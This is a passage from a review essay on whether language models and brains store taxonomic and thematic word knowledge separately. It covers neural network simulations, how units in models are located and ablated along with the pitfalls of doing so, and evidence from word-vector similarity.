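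Depth helped only when the control signal was present. The control signal makes one item produce different activity in different tasks, which obscures what stays constant about the item. An extra layer shields the hub from this signal. In line with this explanation, sending the control signal directly into the deep hub lowered the score by about 0.3 compared with sending it to the outer layers. Depth also slows learning, because the error signal tends to fade as it passes back through the layers. The shortcuts, only about one in 24 of the possible connections, gave the error signal a shorter path and improved both the learned concepts and the speed of learning.

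The design with no hub learned fastest and, like all the others, eventually produced the right features. A network can therefore give correct answers without developing a good shared code for concepts. Similarly, a language model that perfectly answers questions about dogs, bears and leashes could store that knowledge in any of the ways the rival accounts describe.

### Damage to the best design

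Jackson and colleagues then damaged the winning design in two ways. To imitate semantic dementia, they removed between 10 and 35 per cent of the connections to, from and within the hub. To imitate semantic aphasia, they added random noise to the control signal. They matched the two kinds of damage for total errors and compared the types of error each produced.

Networks with a noisy control signal and networks with a damaged hub left out about the same number of correct features. But the noisy signal produced more features from the wrong sense, while hub damage produced more wrong features from the right sense. The researchers compare the first kind of error to that of a patient with semantic aphasia who calls a squirrel "acorn", and the second to that of a patient with semantic dementia who calls a zebra "horse".

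The comparison with "acorn" is loose. An acorn is a separate object found in the squirrel's surroundings, whereas the network produced one of the item's own types of feature at the wrong time. The 16 concepts never appeared together in scenes, so the network learned no thematic relations. The simulation makes a good case for separating storage from control, but it cannot show whether thematic knowledge needs its own hub.

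The 2026 review compares the winning design with electrical recordings that Paul Tiesinga and colleagues published in 2023. The recordings came from the temporal pole, the front tip of the anterior temporal lobe, in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for diagnosis. Participants watched short videos of a man or a woman dragging or grasping an object, and judged either the person's gender or the action. Tiesinga and colleagues treated the gender task as semantic, because it required people to combine information about the face and the hand, and the action task as non-semantic. Participants were 97 per cent accurate on both tasks. The temporal pole's response depended on the task and lasted less than 150 milliseconds, however long the stimulus was.

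Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga find a remarkable convergence between the simulations and the recordings, but they are comparing their own work, since Jackson led the simulations and Tiesinga the recordings. The researchers chose the winning design only for the quality of its concepts, yet it also resembles the brain in having a single hub, several layers leading to that hub and a separate control system. None of this is evidence against a second, thematic hub, because the video experiment included no task about what goes with what.

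### One hub for features and word sequences

Hoffman and colleagues enabled a hub-and-spoke network to learn thematic relations by training it on two tasks at once. When the input was the name of a concrete thing, the network had to produce the thing's sensory and motor features. For nearly every input, it also had to predict the next word, a small-scale version of the task that language models train on.

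The network's vocabulary had 64 words, of which 22 named concrete things such as a deer. These things fell into six categories, and each shared six features with its category and had three of its own. The researchers generated the training sequences from 35 artificial topics, drawing five items at a time from a topic. In the hunting topic, for example, *deer* and *hunter* were both likely to appear. Because people often see objects while hearing about them, the researchers sometimes replaced a word with the features of the thing it named. A hub of 150 units connected the words, features and predictions. Another 150 units held a copy of the hub's previous state, which gave the network a memory of the context.

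After training, the researchers measured how similar the hub's activity was for each pair of concrete things. They also calculated how strongly the training sequences associated the two words:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{xy}}{N_x} + \frac{N_{yx}}{N_y}\right)$$

In this formula, $N_{xy}$ is the number of times word $y$ came immediately after word $x$, and $N_x$ is the number of times $x$ occurred. Pairs from the same category had an average similarity of 0.44, and pairs from different categories averaged 0.01. Among pairs from different categories, similarity rose with association (a correlation of 0.39), and the most strongly associated pairs averaged 0.10. The hub therefore encoded both relations, but words from the same category were much closer together than associated words from different categories.

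That imbalance partly reflects how the researchers wrote the training material. Things in the same category shared features and also tended to share topics, so both training tasks led the network to represent them similarly. Only the prediction task could do this for a deer and a hunter. A different mixture of topics might have given thematic relations more weight.

Hoffman and colleagues next gave the network multiple-choice questions. On taxonomic questions, it had to pick an item from the same category as the question item. On thematic questions, it had to pick one from a different category that had often occurred with the question item. The intact network answered more than 90 per cent of each kind correctly. Removing 30 per cent of the hub's links harmed performance on both kinds to a similar extent. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated damage to control by switching off a mechanism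 that helps the network find weak associations and by adding noise to the choice of answer. This too harmed both kinds similarly. Thematic scores were slightly lower overall, but those questions had four options and the taxonomic ones had three.

A single hub should produce this pattern, and patients with semantic dementia and semantic aphasia had shown it on similar tests. One weakness of the test is that the network answered both kinds of question by choosing the option it predicted most strongly as the next word. The taxonomic questions therefore partly tested which words occur together, and damage may well impair both kinds of answer together, since both rely on the same output. However, Hoffman and colleagues found that, after damage to the hub, how often two words had occurred together added almost nothing to predictions of which questions the network got right. This finding came from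 a wider set of questions, with abstract words as well as concrete ones, but it suggests that the damage harmed more than word prediction.

The 32 abstract words in the vocabulary are the closest parallel to a language model trained only on text, because the network received no features for them and learned them only from the words around them. *Journey*, for example, still ended up near the vehicles in the hub and partly activated their features, which Hoffman and colleagues call acquired embodiment. Word sequences alone were enough to place these words in the same hub as everything else, although in this network the concrete words and their features had also shaped that hub.

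### Two stores by design

Mirman, Walker and Graziano (2011), in *A Tale of Two Semantic Systems*, built the dual-hub account into a network. One layer represented the features of things and another represented events such as eating. Both fed a third layer, which led to the names of 16 concepts in four categories. The researchers trained the network to produce pairs of words that described an event, then tested it on naming single things from their features.

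They wanted to reproduce the naming errors that stroke patients make. In some simulations they cut 20 per cent of the connections between the feature layer and the layer it fed, to imitate damage to the anterior temporal lobe. In others they cut half the connections from the event layer, to imitate damage to temporoparietal cortex. The table shows the share of the possible names' activity that went to the right answer and to each of its two kinds of rival, averaged over 20 networks.

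| Network | Right name | Taxonomic rivals | Thematic rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.703 | 0.158 | 0.139 |
| Damage to event connections | 0.687 | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| Damage to feature connections | 0.661 | 0.181 | 0.158 |

Mirman, Walker and Graziano report a double dissociation, but their figures support only half of it. Damage to the event connections strengthened thematic rivals by 0.015 and taxonomic rivals by only 0.001. Damage to the feature connections strengthened taxonomic rivals by 0.023 and thematic rivals by 0.019, and taxonomic rivals made up 53 per cent of the rival activity both before and after this damage. So even in a network built with two stores, damaging one of them did not selectively affect the errors. Both stores sent information to the names through a shared layer, and damage on one side affected the competition as a whole.

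The researchers also used the network to predict that taxonomic rivals should become active earlier and more strongly than thematic ones in healthy people. To test this, they tracked the eyes of 15 older adults who heard a word and clicked on the matching picture out of four. People glanced at pictures of related things more than at unrelated ones, and these glances peaked about 900 milliseconds after the word began for taxonomic pairs and about 1,100 milliseconds for thematic pairs. The prediction was right, but it lends little support to the idea of separate stores. The researchers explain that thematic rivals became active late because the network had trained on two-word sequences and was preparing the next word. A network with one store and the same training might show the same delay.

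None of this explains why a brain or a network would develop two stores if nobody built them in. In their 2017 review, Mirman and colleagues propose two principles that could lead to such a division. The first is that taxonomic and thematic relations depend on different features, as in Plunkett and Angulo-Chavira's description of the two hubs, so regions that receive different features may come to specialise. The second is that the two relations take different processing to extract. Finding what a dog has in common with a bear requires comparing their features, while finding that a dog goes with a leash requires a record of which things occur together.

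A model that learns only from text receives all its information through one channel, so the principle about features gives little reason to expect separate components. The principle about processing could still apply, because taxonomic and thematic relations produce different patterns in text.

### Different behaviour without separate stores

Taxonomic and thematic relations can also have different effects within a single system. In *Similarity-induced interference or facilitation in language production reflects representation, not selection*, Oppenheim and Nozari (2024) studied people who repeatedly named small sets of pictures. People are usually slower to name pictures of one kind, such as a bear, a wolf and a dog, than unrelated pictures. An experiment that varied the two relations independently confirmed that taxonomic sets consistently slow naming and thematic sets do not.

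Oppenheim and Nozari explain this result by two opposing influences on the same process, though a proponent of two hubs might take it as evidence for separate stores. Naming a picture causes a small amount of learning that makes related names harder to retrieve later. It also leaves some of the word's features active, which makes other words with those features easier to retrieve. Related pictures slow people down when this leftover activity is weak and help them when it is strong enough.

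Oppenheim and Nozari trained a network on sequences in which thematically related words often followed one another. The network acquired stronger leftover activity for thematic features than for taxonomic ones. This makes sense because a feature that stays active is useful if the next word is likely to share it. The network reproduced effects ranging from interference to facilitation, depending on the strength of the leftover activity. The result did not depend on whether the words competed for selection, which had been the main point of dispute among researchers in this area.

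The simulations show that a difference in behaviour can come from the order of words in training. Ordinary text also tends to put thematically related words near one another, so a language model could respond to context differently in thematic and taxonomic tests without keeping the two kinds of knowledge in separate components. The simulations do not show that the two relations use the same units, because the network had features that were specifically thematic.

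### From small networks to transformers

In Hoffman and colleagues' network, a single hub was enough to learn both taxonomic and thematic relations, and damaging it made the network lose both. The comparison of seven designs showed that a single deep hub does better than the alternatives when a network has to combine several senses and also adapt to the task. There are reasons to doubt that these results carry over directly to transformers trained on text.

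In the 2021 study, a hub was useful because information arrived through three separate senses and had to be combined somewhere. A text-only transformer has one kind of input, and every token passes through the same layers. Its information is together from the start, so there is no pressure to gather concepts in one small part of the network.

The shortcuts also differ from the skip connections in deep artificial networks. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga point out that their shortcuts join individual pairs of units through learned connections, whereas skip connections carry everything in one layer forward to a later one. A transformer's residual stream works in the second way. The simulations suggest that sparse shortcuts into a hub help and that routes around a hub discourage its use. A residual stream could plausibly have either effect.

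Training by back-propagation may make these networks less realistic as models of the brain, which is a common objection to them, but it makes them more like language models. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* describes a simulation of semantic dementia that avoids back-propagation and strengthens connections only by rules that are well supported by evidence from real cortex. Unlike the hub-and-spoke networks, it does not fix the location of concepts in advance.

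Hoffman and colleagues removed links from across the hub without targeting either relation, so even for these small networks, the results can't show whether different units handle taxonomic and thematic relations. If some of the hub's 150 units handled mainly taxonomic relations and others mainly thematic ones, such widespread damage would still have harmed both. To find out, a researcher would have to identify the units that respond most to each relation and remove each set in turn.

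## How components are located and ablated, and what the results can show

Running that experiment on a language model takes several steps, and almost every one involves a choice that can change the result.

### Choosing the units

The word pairs have to isolate the relation, so taxonomic pairs such as dog–bear and thematic pairs such as dog–leash need unrelated controls such as dog–saddle. Across the whole set, the taxonomic and thematic pairs should also match in word length, word frequency, and how often the intact model gets them right. Otherwise the researcher may find units that respond to rare words or hard questions rather than to either relation.

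AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed their materials from neuroscience when they searched for units that respond to language. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every number in the output of every layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which makes 131,072 units. They scored each unit with Welch's t-test:

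$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_0^2/n_0}}$$

Here $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the unit's average activations for the two kinds of material, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of items. If a unit averaged 1.2 for taxonomic pairs and 0.8 for unrelated pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 and 240 pairs of each kind, its score would be about 4.4. The researcher ranks the units by this score and keeps the top few. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept between 0.125 and 1 per cent of units.

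Some units will always rank highest, however, even if none has a real preference. In that case, about 1,311 of the 131,072 units (1 per cent) would still score above 2.3 by chance. A high score therefore only makes a unit a candidate for ablation.

The choice of control also limits what a researcher can find. If she compares taxonomic pairs directly with thematic pairs, units with high positive scores form the taxonomic set and those with high negative scores form the thematic set. The two sets therefore can't share a unit, and a hub that responds equally to both relations is left out of both. Comparing each relation with unrelated pairs avoids this, but also picks up units that respond to any related pair.

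A t-score measures only how a unit responds to a relation. Attribution scores estimate how much the model's answer depends on the unit. Let $m$ be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If ablation would change a unit's activation from $a$ to $a'$, the effect on $m$ is roughly

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where the derivative measures how fast $m$ changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the network supplies the derivatives for all the units, so the researcher doesn't have to ablate them one by one. But the formula treats the effect as a straight line, and the estimate can be badly wrong when the true relationship curves. She still has to carry out the ablation to check.

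### Switching them off

Zero ablation sets each chosen activation to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to treat it as neutral. If a unit's activation normally stays between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which would be about 5 for this unit. Resample ablation uses the activation from a different input, such as an unrelated pair of words. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), add a fourth method, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the model least. Any remaining damage is then more likely to come from lost information than from a strange input.

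The choice of ablation method affects results, but not always in the same direction. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, so more components had to stay in the model to preserve its performance. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports the reverse in networks that classify images, where zero ablation did much less damage than mean ablation. This may be because zero was a common activation in those networks. A result is therefore safer if it holds under more than one method.

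Mean ablation also requires a reference set that includes more than taxonomic questions. Suppose a unit has a steady high value on every taxonomic question and a low value elsewhere. Replacing its activation with its average over taxonomic questions would change almost nothing, because that average is also high.

### Reading the scores

The questions used to test an ablation must be different from those used to choose the units. Ideally, researchers hold out whole words as well as pairs, because units chosen using dog–bear may matter for *dog* and not for the relation between the two words.

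In this invented example, the intact model correctly answers 90 per cent of taxonomic questions and 90 per cent of thematic questions. Set A is the 1 per cent of units with the highest taxonomic scores, and set B is the 1 per cent with the highest thematic scores. The researcher ablates set A, restores it, and then ablates set B.

| Units removed | Taxonomic score | Thematic score |
|---|---|---|
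| None | 90 | 90 |
| Set A | 60 | 86 |
| Set B | 85 | 62 |
| Random units, same number | 88 | 88 |

The selectivity of an ablation is the drop on the relation it targets minus the drop on the other:

$$\text{set A: } (90-60)-(90-86) = 26 \qquad \text{set B: } (90-62)-(90-85) = 23$$

With 500 questions of each kind, each selectivity has a standard error of about 3 points, so both are far too large to be due to chance. On these figures, the two kinds of knowledge are separable.

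The same procedure would give different results in a model with one shared hub or with no hub. These scores are also invented.

| Units removed | Shared hub: taxonomic | Shared hub: thematic | No hub: taxonomic | No hub: thematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 61 | 63 | 87 | 88 |
| Set B | 62 | 60 | 88 | 86 |
| Random units, same number | 88 | 89 | 88 | 87 |

Selectivity is 1 or 2 points in both models, well within the error. Only the comparison with random units distinguishes the models. Ablating the chosen sets does far more damage than ablating random ones in the model with a hub, but not in the other.

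Researchers usually ablate component sets of several sizes, because an ablation large enough to reduce both scores to the guessing level of 50 per cent would hide any selectivity.

### The random comparison

Published studies show why ablations need a random comparison. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) describes an ablation of 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1 per cent of the neurons in the model. This changed the part of speech of the model's predicted next word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 3.6 per cent when an equal number of random neurons was removed from each layer. Matching the numbers layer by layer is a good precaution because some layers are more fragile than others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) similarly spreads the ablation in proportion across layers,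 so that damage to one critical layer cannot explain the result.

Removing weights at random can also change a model's output. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing the weights that compute attention keys in 13 layers of a small model cut the average length of its replies from 27.4 to 2.9, while matched random removals left it at 27.3. Removing a much larger block of MLP weights cut the average to 1.0, but matched random removals raised it to 36.3.

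*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have aphasia. Disturbing random units reproduced the patients' overall pattern of errors as well as disturbing an equal number of units chosen by a localiser. Without the random sets, the resemblance to patients would have looked like evidence for specialised units. The amount and kind of damage seemed to matter more than which units were disturbed, although the comparison covered patients as a group and matches to individual patients might differ.

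Even if ablating a set of units does more damage than ablating random ones, this is not enough to show that the set is a separate component. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes ablations of units associated with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Both ablations lowered scores on an aphasia test more than random ones did. In a standard model, though, the two score curves soon converged as the researchers removed up to 2 per cent of the units. The two deficits were therefore hard to tell apart, which left only weak evidence that the two sets of units had different functions.

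### How much overlap to expect by chance

Researchers often report how many units two sets have in common, using the Jaccard overlap: the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. If each set is an independent random choice of a fraction $p$ of $N$ units, the two sets share $p^2N$ units on average and together contain $2pN - p^2N$. The expected overlap is therefore about

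$$J \approx \frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For the top 1 per cent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5 per cent. In a model with 131,072 units, each set has about 1,311 units, and two sets would share about 13 by chance. Even an overlap of 5 per cent is about ten times the chance level.

This baseline assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter either set. If both sets came entirely from the same quarter of the layers, each would take up 4 per cent of the units there, and the expected overlap would rise to about 2 per cent. That increase would reflect the sets' concentration in the same layers, so a fairer baseline draws random sets with the same number of units per layer as the real ones. Even an overlap far from the baseline can't replace ablation, because two sets with no units in common may both be necessary for both relations. Sets that share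 many units may also differ in the few that matter most.

### Unequal difficulty and frequency

If an ablation harms taxonomic answers more than thematic ones, the taxonomic questions may just need more from the same system. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of someone with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but be unable to run, even though both activities use the knee.

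Word frequency can have the same effect. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which didn't, and presented some of them 20 times as often as others. As he removed connections, the network tended to first lose the items it had learned last, which were rare or irregular. Common irregular items survived longer than rare regular ones. If the thematic pairs in a test appear together in text more often than the taxonomic pairs, almost any ablation could appear to target taxonomic knowledge.

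Matching the questions removes much of this risk, and a second ablation with the opposite effect removes more. But even two opposite effects can come from a single resource. Suppose a small ablation leaves taxonomic and thematic scores of 84 and 76, and a larger ablation of the same kind leaves 52 and 64. The small one harms thematic answers more and the large one harms taxonomic answers more, which fits the definition of a double dissociation. A single resource can produce this pattern if, as the ablation grows, the thematic score falls early and levels off while the taxonomic score holds up for longer and then drops steeply.

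Researchers can detect this by comparing the two ablations on each task. If both tasks draw on one resource and neither gets worse when more of it is available, the ablation that leaves more of the resource must leave both scores at least as high. In this example, the small ablation does leave both scores higher, so one resource could explain both results. In the earlier example, ablating set A left a lower taxonomic score than ablating set B (60 against 85) but a higher thematic score (86 against 62), which a single resource of this kind could not produce.

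### Double dissociations without modules

A more basic objection is that a system with no specialised parts can also produce a double dissociation. The classic demonstration is David Plaut's 1995 paper *Double dissociation without modularity*, in which he damaged a network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Removing connections from the letter units mostly impaired its reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on an exact meaning, mostly impaired its reading of concrete words. Patients show both patterns. One read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, and another read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones.

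No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words. Bullinaria explains that the concrete words had richer sets of semantic features and so relied more on the clean-up units, while the abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters. He argues that the conflict between Plaut's result and his own work is mainly about whether to call the two damaged places modules.

Malharin and colleagues used a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They made 100 damaged copies by removing random connections. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but in some copies the reverse happened. A researcher who picked one copy of each kind, as a neuropsychologist might pick two striking patients, would find a double dissociation even though both copies had random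 damage to the same set of connections.

This is less of a problem for experiments on language models, because the researcher can repeat each ablation and report the average instead of the most extreme cases. Bullinaria also found that such contradictory results tend to vanish in larger networks. In a small network, one unit may contribute so much to the output that it acts as a module by itself. He estimates that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its results become reliable.

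Plaut's result limits what a researcher can conclude. If ablating sets A and B gave the scores in the invented example, taxonomic and thematic knowledge would be separable, but set A would not necessarily store taxonomic knowledge. It might compare features, or refine a rough idea of what a dog is, and taxonomic questions might need that step more than thematic questions do. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater rejects double dissociation as a general test for modules, but adds that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

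### Knowledge that no single unit holds

Conversely, a failed double dissociation does not show that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable. Suppose a model carries a taxonomic signal $x$ and a thematic signal $y$ in two units with activations $x+y$ and $x-y$. Removing either unit harms both kinds of knowledge. But half the sum of the two activations is $x$, and half their difference is $y$, so a researcher can remove either signal and leave the other intact by ablating one of these combinations instead of a single unit.

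Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a method. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ to get new coordinates $z = Qh$, and divide these into a block for each function and a remainder. They then set one block to zero, multiply by $Q^{-1}$, and return the altered activations to the network. Of the three kinds of matrix they tried, the strictest only reorders the units, the next allows rotations, and the loosest allows any well-behaved reversible transformation.

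They tested this on small recurrent networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The table shows their index of double dissociation for these two tasks, in networks using each of two activation functions. Higher values mean a clearer separation.

| What the researchers removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
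|---|---|---|
| Sets of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks found by any reversible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating single units would have made the two tasks look inseparable. Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models, but they mainly tested whether similar sentences lay close together in each subspace. That is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answers.

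More freedom in choosing what to remove also allows more kinds of error. A search over all possible directions may fit chance patterns in the training examples, so testing on held-out questions matters even more. Removing a chosen direction can also change the model's behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use.

### Compensation and collapse

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components may make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. If an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, but removing the head lowers the score by only 1.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that many heads in later layers show self-repair,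 though it is imperfect.

A small drop is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing, and uneven self-repair could distort a comparison of the two relations. If other components could compensate for the loss of set A but not set B, the model would appear to have specialised thematic units but no taxonomic ones. One remedy is to measure a component's direct contribution to the answer as well as the effect of removing it. Another is to ablate likely substitutes at the same time and compare the result with that of ablating random sets of the same total size.

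Ablation can also do far too much damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss would cripple the whole model. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, counting over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model. They added noise to the input and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one after another until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen at least tenfold.

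Zeroing as few as three neurons was enough to disable a model. In a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it raised perplexity from 9.98 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$, far worse than guessing tokens at random. The critical neurons were mostly in the outer layers, in the part of the MLP that shrinks its result back to the size of the residual stream. Removing only some of them did little, but removing the full set caused a sudden collapse. Qin and colleagues found that in three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores fell to zero on all seven benchmarks they tried, including ones for mathematics, coding and factual questions.

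If a localiser happened to select such neurons, taxonomic and thematic scores would fall together, which would look like evidence of a shared hub. The usual comparison with random sets of neurons would not expose the error, because a random 1 per cent of the neurons would contain all three critical ones only about once in a million draws. Researchers also need to test the model on questions that depend on neither relation, such as simple grammar or arithmetic, and measure its perplexity on ordinary text. If these results also get much worse, the ablation has damaged the model generally and reveals little about how it stores taxonomic or thematic knowledge.

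### Finding, ablating and editing

Changing what a model knows by editing its weights does not prove that the knowledge was stored where the edit was made. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers of a model, then changed individual facts by editing weights there. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues compared how strongly tracing pointed to each layer with how well edits to that layer worked. For ordinary edits, the tracing score did not predict success. Even with a type of edit designed to match the tracing method, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing score did.

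Later studies reached similar conclusions. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that interventions to make a model more truthful worked about as well on random attention heads as on heads selected by a localisation method. The same year, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues tested methods for making a model forget specific knowledge and found that confining the changes to the region known to hold that knowledge did not always help.

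"Located" can therefore mean that a researcher can read the knowledge from certain components, that the model can't use the knowledge without them, or that changing their weights changes the knowledge. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. The dispute over taxonomic and thematic knowledge is mainly about the second, which researchers test by ablation.

A claim about location also means little until the researcher says what she tested and how. A full statement for the invented example might read as follows.

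| What the claim should specify | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The knowledge and the test | taxonomic and thematic relations between common nouns; 500 two-option questions of each kind, with words not used to choose the units |
| The meaning of "located" | the model needs these components to answer |
| The kind of component | units in the output of each layer |
| The amount removed | 1 per cent of all units for each relation |
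| The procedure | t-scores against unrelated pairs; mean ablation; repeated random sets with the same number of units per layer |

Two studies that differ in any of these rows may reach different conclusions without either being wrong. If one removes units and the other removes directions, even the amounts they remove aren't comparable, because a single direction can involve every unit in a layer.

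## Evidence from word similarity and the geometry of representations

Researchers can also study a model without removing any part of it, by comparing the vectors (lists of numbers) that a layer computes for different words. They treat each vector as a point in space. If the point for *dog* lies near those for *bear* and *leash*, the model has probably learned both the taxonomic and the thematic relation, whichever components it uses.

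### How text carries both relations

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trace this approach to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in 1954 that the difference in meaning between two words, such as *oculist* and *lawyer*, roughly matches the difference between the words that surround them. Dogs and bears both growl, sleep and get hungry, so writers use similar words around *dog* and *bear* even when they never mention the two animals together. *Dog* and *leash* are connected more directly, because writers use both words to describe a walk.

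Magnus Sahlgren argued in 2008, as Cao and colleagues discuss, that a program that compares words' neighbours should do better on words that can replace each other, while one that records which words occur together should do better on words that combine. Language models learn both patterns, because in learning to predict the next word they also learn which words can replace each other. After "we heard the hungry", a model should give some probability to both *dog* and *bear*, since either would fit.

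Early programs for making word vectors used only the words within a fixed distance of the target word, a span called the context window. In this invented example, the first three columns show counts of words right next to the target, and the last two show counts of words elsewhere in the same paragraph.

| Target | hungry | growled | held | park | forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
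| bear | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| leash | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Researchers usually measure how close two vectors $a$ and $b$ are by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a narrow window, which covers only the first three columns, the cosine for *dog* and *bear* is

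$$\frac{3\times4 + 4\times3 + 1\times0}{\sqrt{26}\times\sqrt{25}} = \frac{24}{25.5} = 0.94$$

and the cosine for *dog* and *leash* is 0.20. With a wide window, which covers all five columns, *dog* and *bear* drop to 0.27, while *dog* and *leash* rise to 0.83. The narrow window picks up words that can fill the same slot in a sentence, and the wide one picks up words from the same scene. By changing the width of the window, the makers of early word vectors could therefore shift the balance between taxonomic and thematic relations. A transformer has no fixed window of this kind, because its attention heads learn which of the available words to draw on.

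The balance also depends on the training text. Kacmajor and colleagues describe a method that Josu Goikoetxea and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program moves at random through WordNet, a hand-built database that links words by meaning, and records the words it passes. In the resulting text, words for things of the same kind appear side by side. An unmodified standard program such as word2vec learns taxonomic relations when trained on this text.

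### Benchmarks for similarity and relatedness

Researchers have long judged word vectors by how well their cosines match people's ratings of word pairs, but different benchmarks ask people to rate different things. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that SimLex-999, a widely used benchmark from 2015, isolates taxonomic similarity. WordSim-353, from 2002, measures a broader relatedness that mixes taxonomic and thematic relations.

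Opposites such as *hot* and *cold* also score highly on this broader relatedness because they occur in similar contexts, even though they do not play complementary roles in a scene.

Datasets can give the same pair of words very different ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, *breakfast* and *dinner* have a similarity of 0.941 in Landrigan and Mirman's 2016 ratings, but only 0.149 in SimLex-999. The two meals belong to the same category, but one cannot replace the other. *Camel* and *desert* have a relatedness of 0.903 in Landrigan and Mirman's ratings and 0.580 in a third dataset, MEN.

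This affects the ranking of models. Kacmajor and colleagues report that models trained on text did badly on taxonomic datasets, while models based on distances in WordNet did badly on thematic ones. A researcher who used only one kind of dataset could therefore conclude that either approach was the better account of meaning, depending on which kind they used.

### Separate scores for the two relations

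Cosine similarity gives one number for each pair of words, so it cannot show whether the words are close because they name similar things or because those things occur in the same situations. Xiao and colleagues trained a small network to give two numbers, one for taxonomic similarity and one for thematic relatedness. They had three language models rate 71,346 word pairs on both scales, giving a reason before each rating. The network learned to predict the average ratings from an OpenAI embedding model's vectors and eight WordNet features.

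The researchers tested the network by comparing its scores with human ratings of the 659 pairs in Landrigan and Mirman's dataset. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 (two methods put the pairs in opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). BERT is an early transformer from Google.

| Method | Taxonomic similarity | Thematic relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.667 | 0.506 |
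| Cosine of BERT vectors | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| Cosine of OpenAI vectors | 0.347 | 0.182 |
| Closeness in WordNet | 0.620 | −0.374 |

The plain cosines agreed weakly with both sets of ratings. The trained network did much better, which suggests that the vectors hold information about both relations that a cosine does not capture. But the network also used WordNet features. WordNet alone did almost as well on similarity, and reversing its scores would give a correlation of 0.374 with relatedness, so these results do not show how much of the network's success came from the vectors.

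Xiao and colleagues used the network to study topic models, programs that find groups of words characteristic of the themes in a set of documents. From a collection of Reuters news, a topic model called LDA, which relies on words occurring together, produced the group *gold, reserves, production, ounces, mine*, which describes a scene. From the same collection, a topic model that clusters BERT vectors produced *rise, increase, fall, decline, drop*, which are words that could fill the same slot in a sentence.

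The difference affected how well the programs did on different tasks. In matching Reuters documents to news categories, LDA put a correct category in its top three for 58.5 per cent of documents, compared with 24.7 per cent for TNTM, which uses transformer vectors. When the programs had to find the same documents for two synonyms, such as *increase* and *rise*, the overlap between the two sets of results was 0.94 for TNTM and 0.23 for LDA. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of reversal a double dissociation, but they compared different programs and did not damage any of them. The reversal shows that the two relations are useful for different tasks, but it is not direct evidence of where a single language model stores them.

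### Models' choices and people's choices

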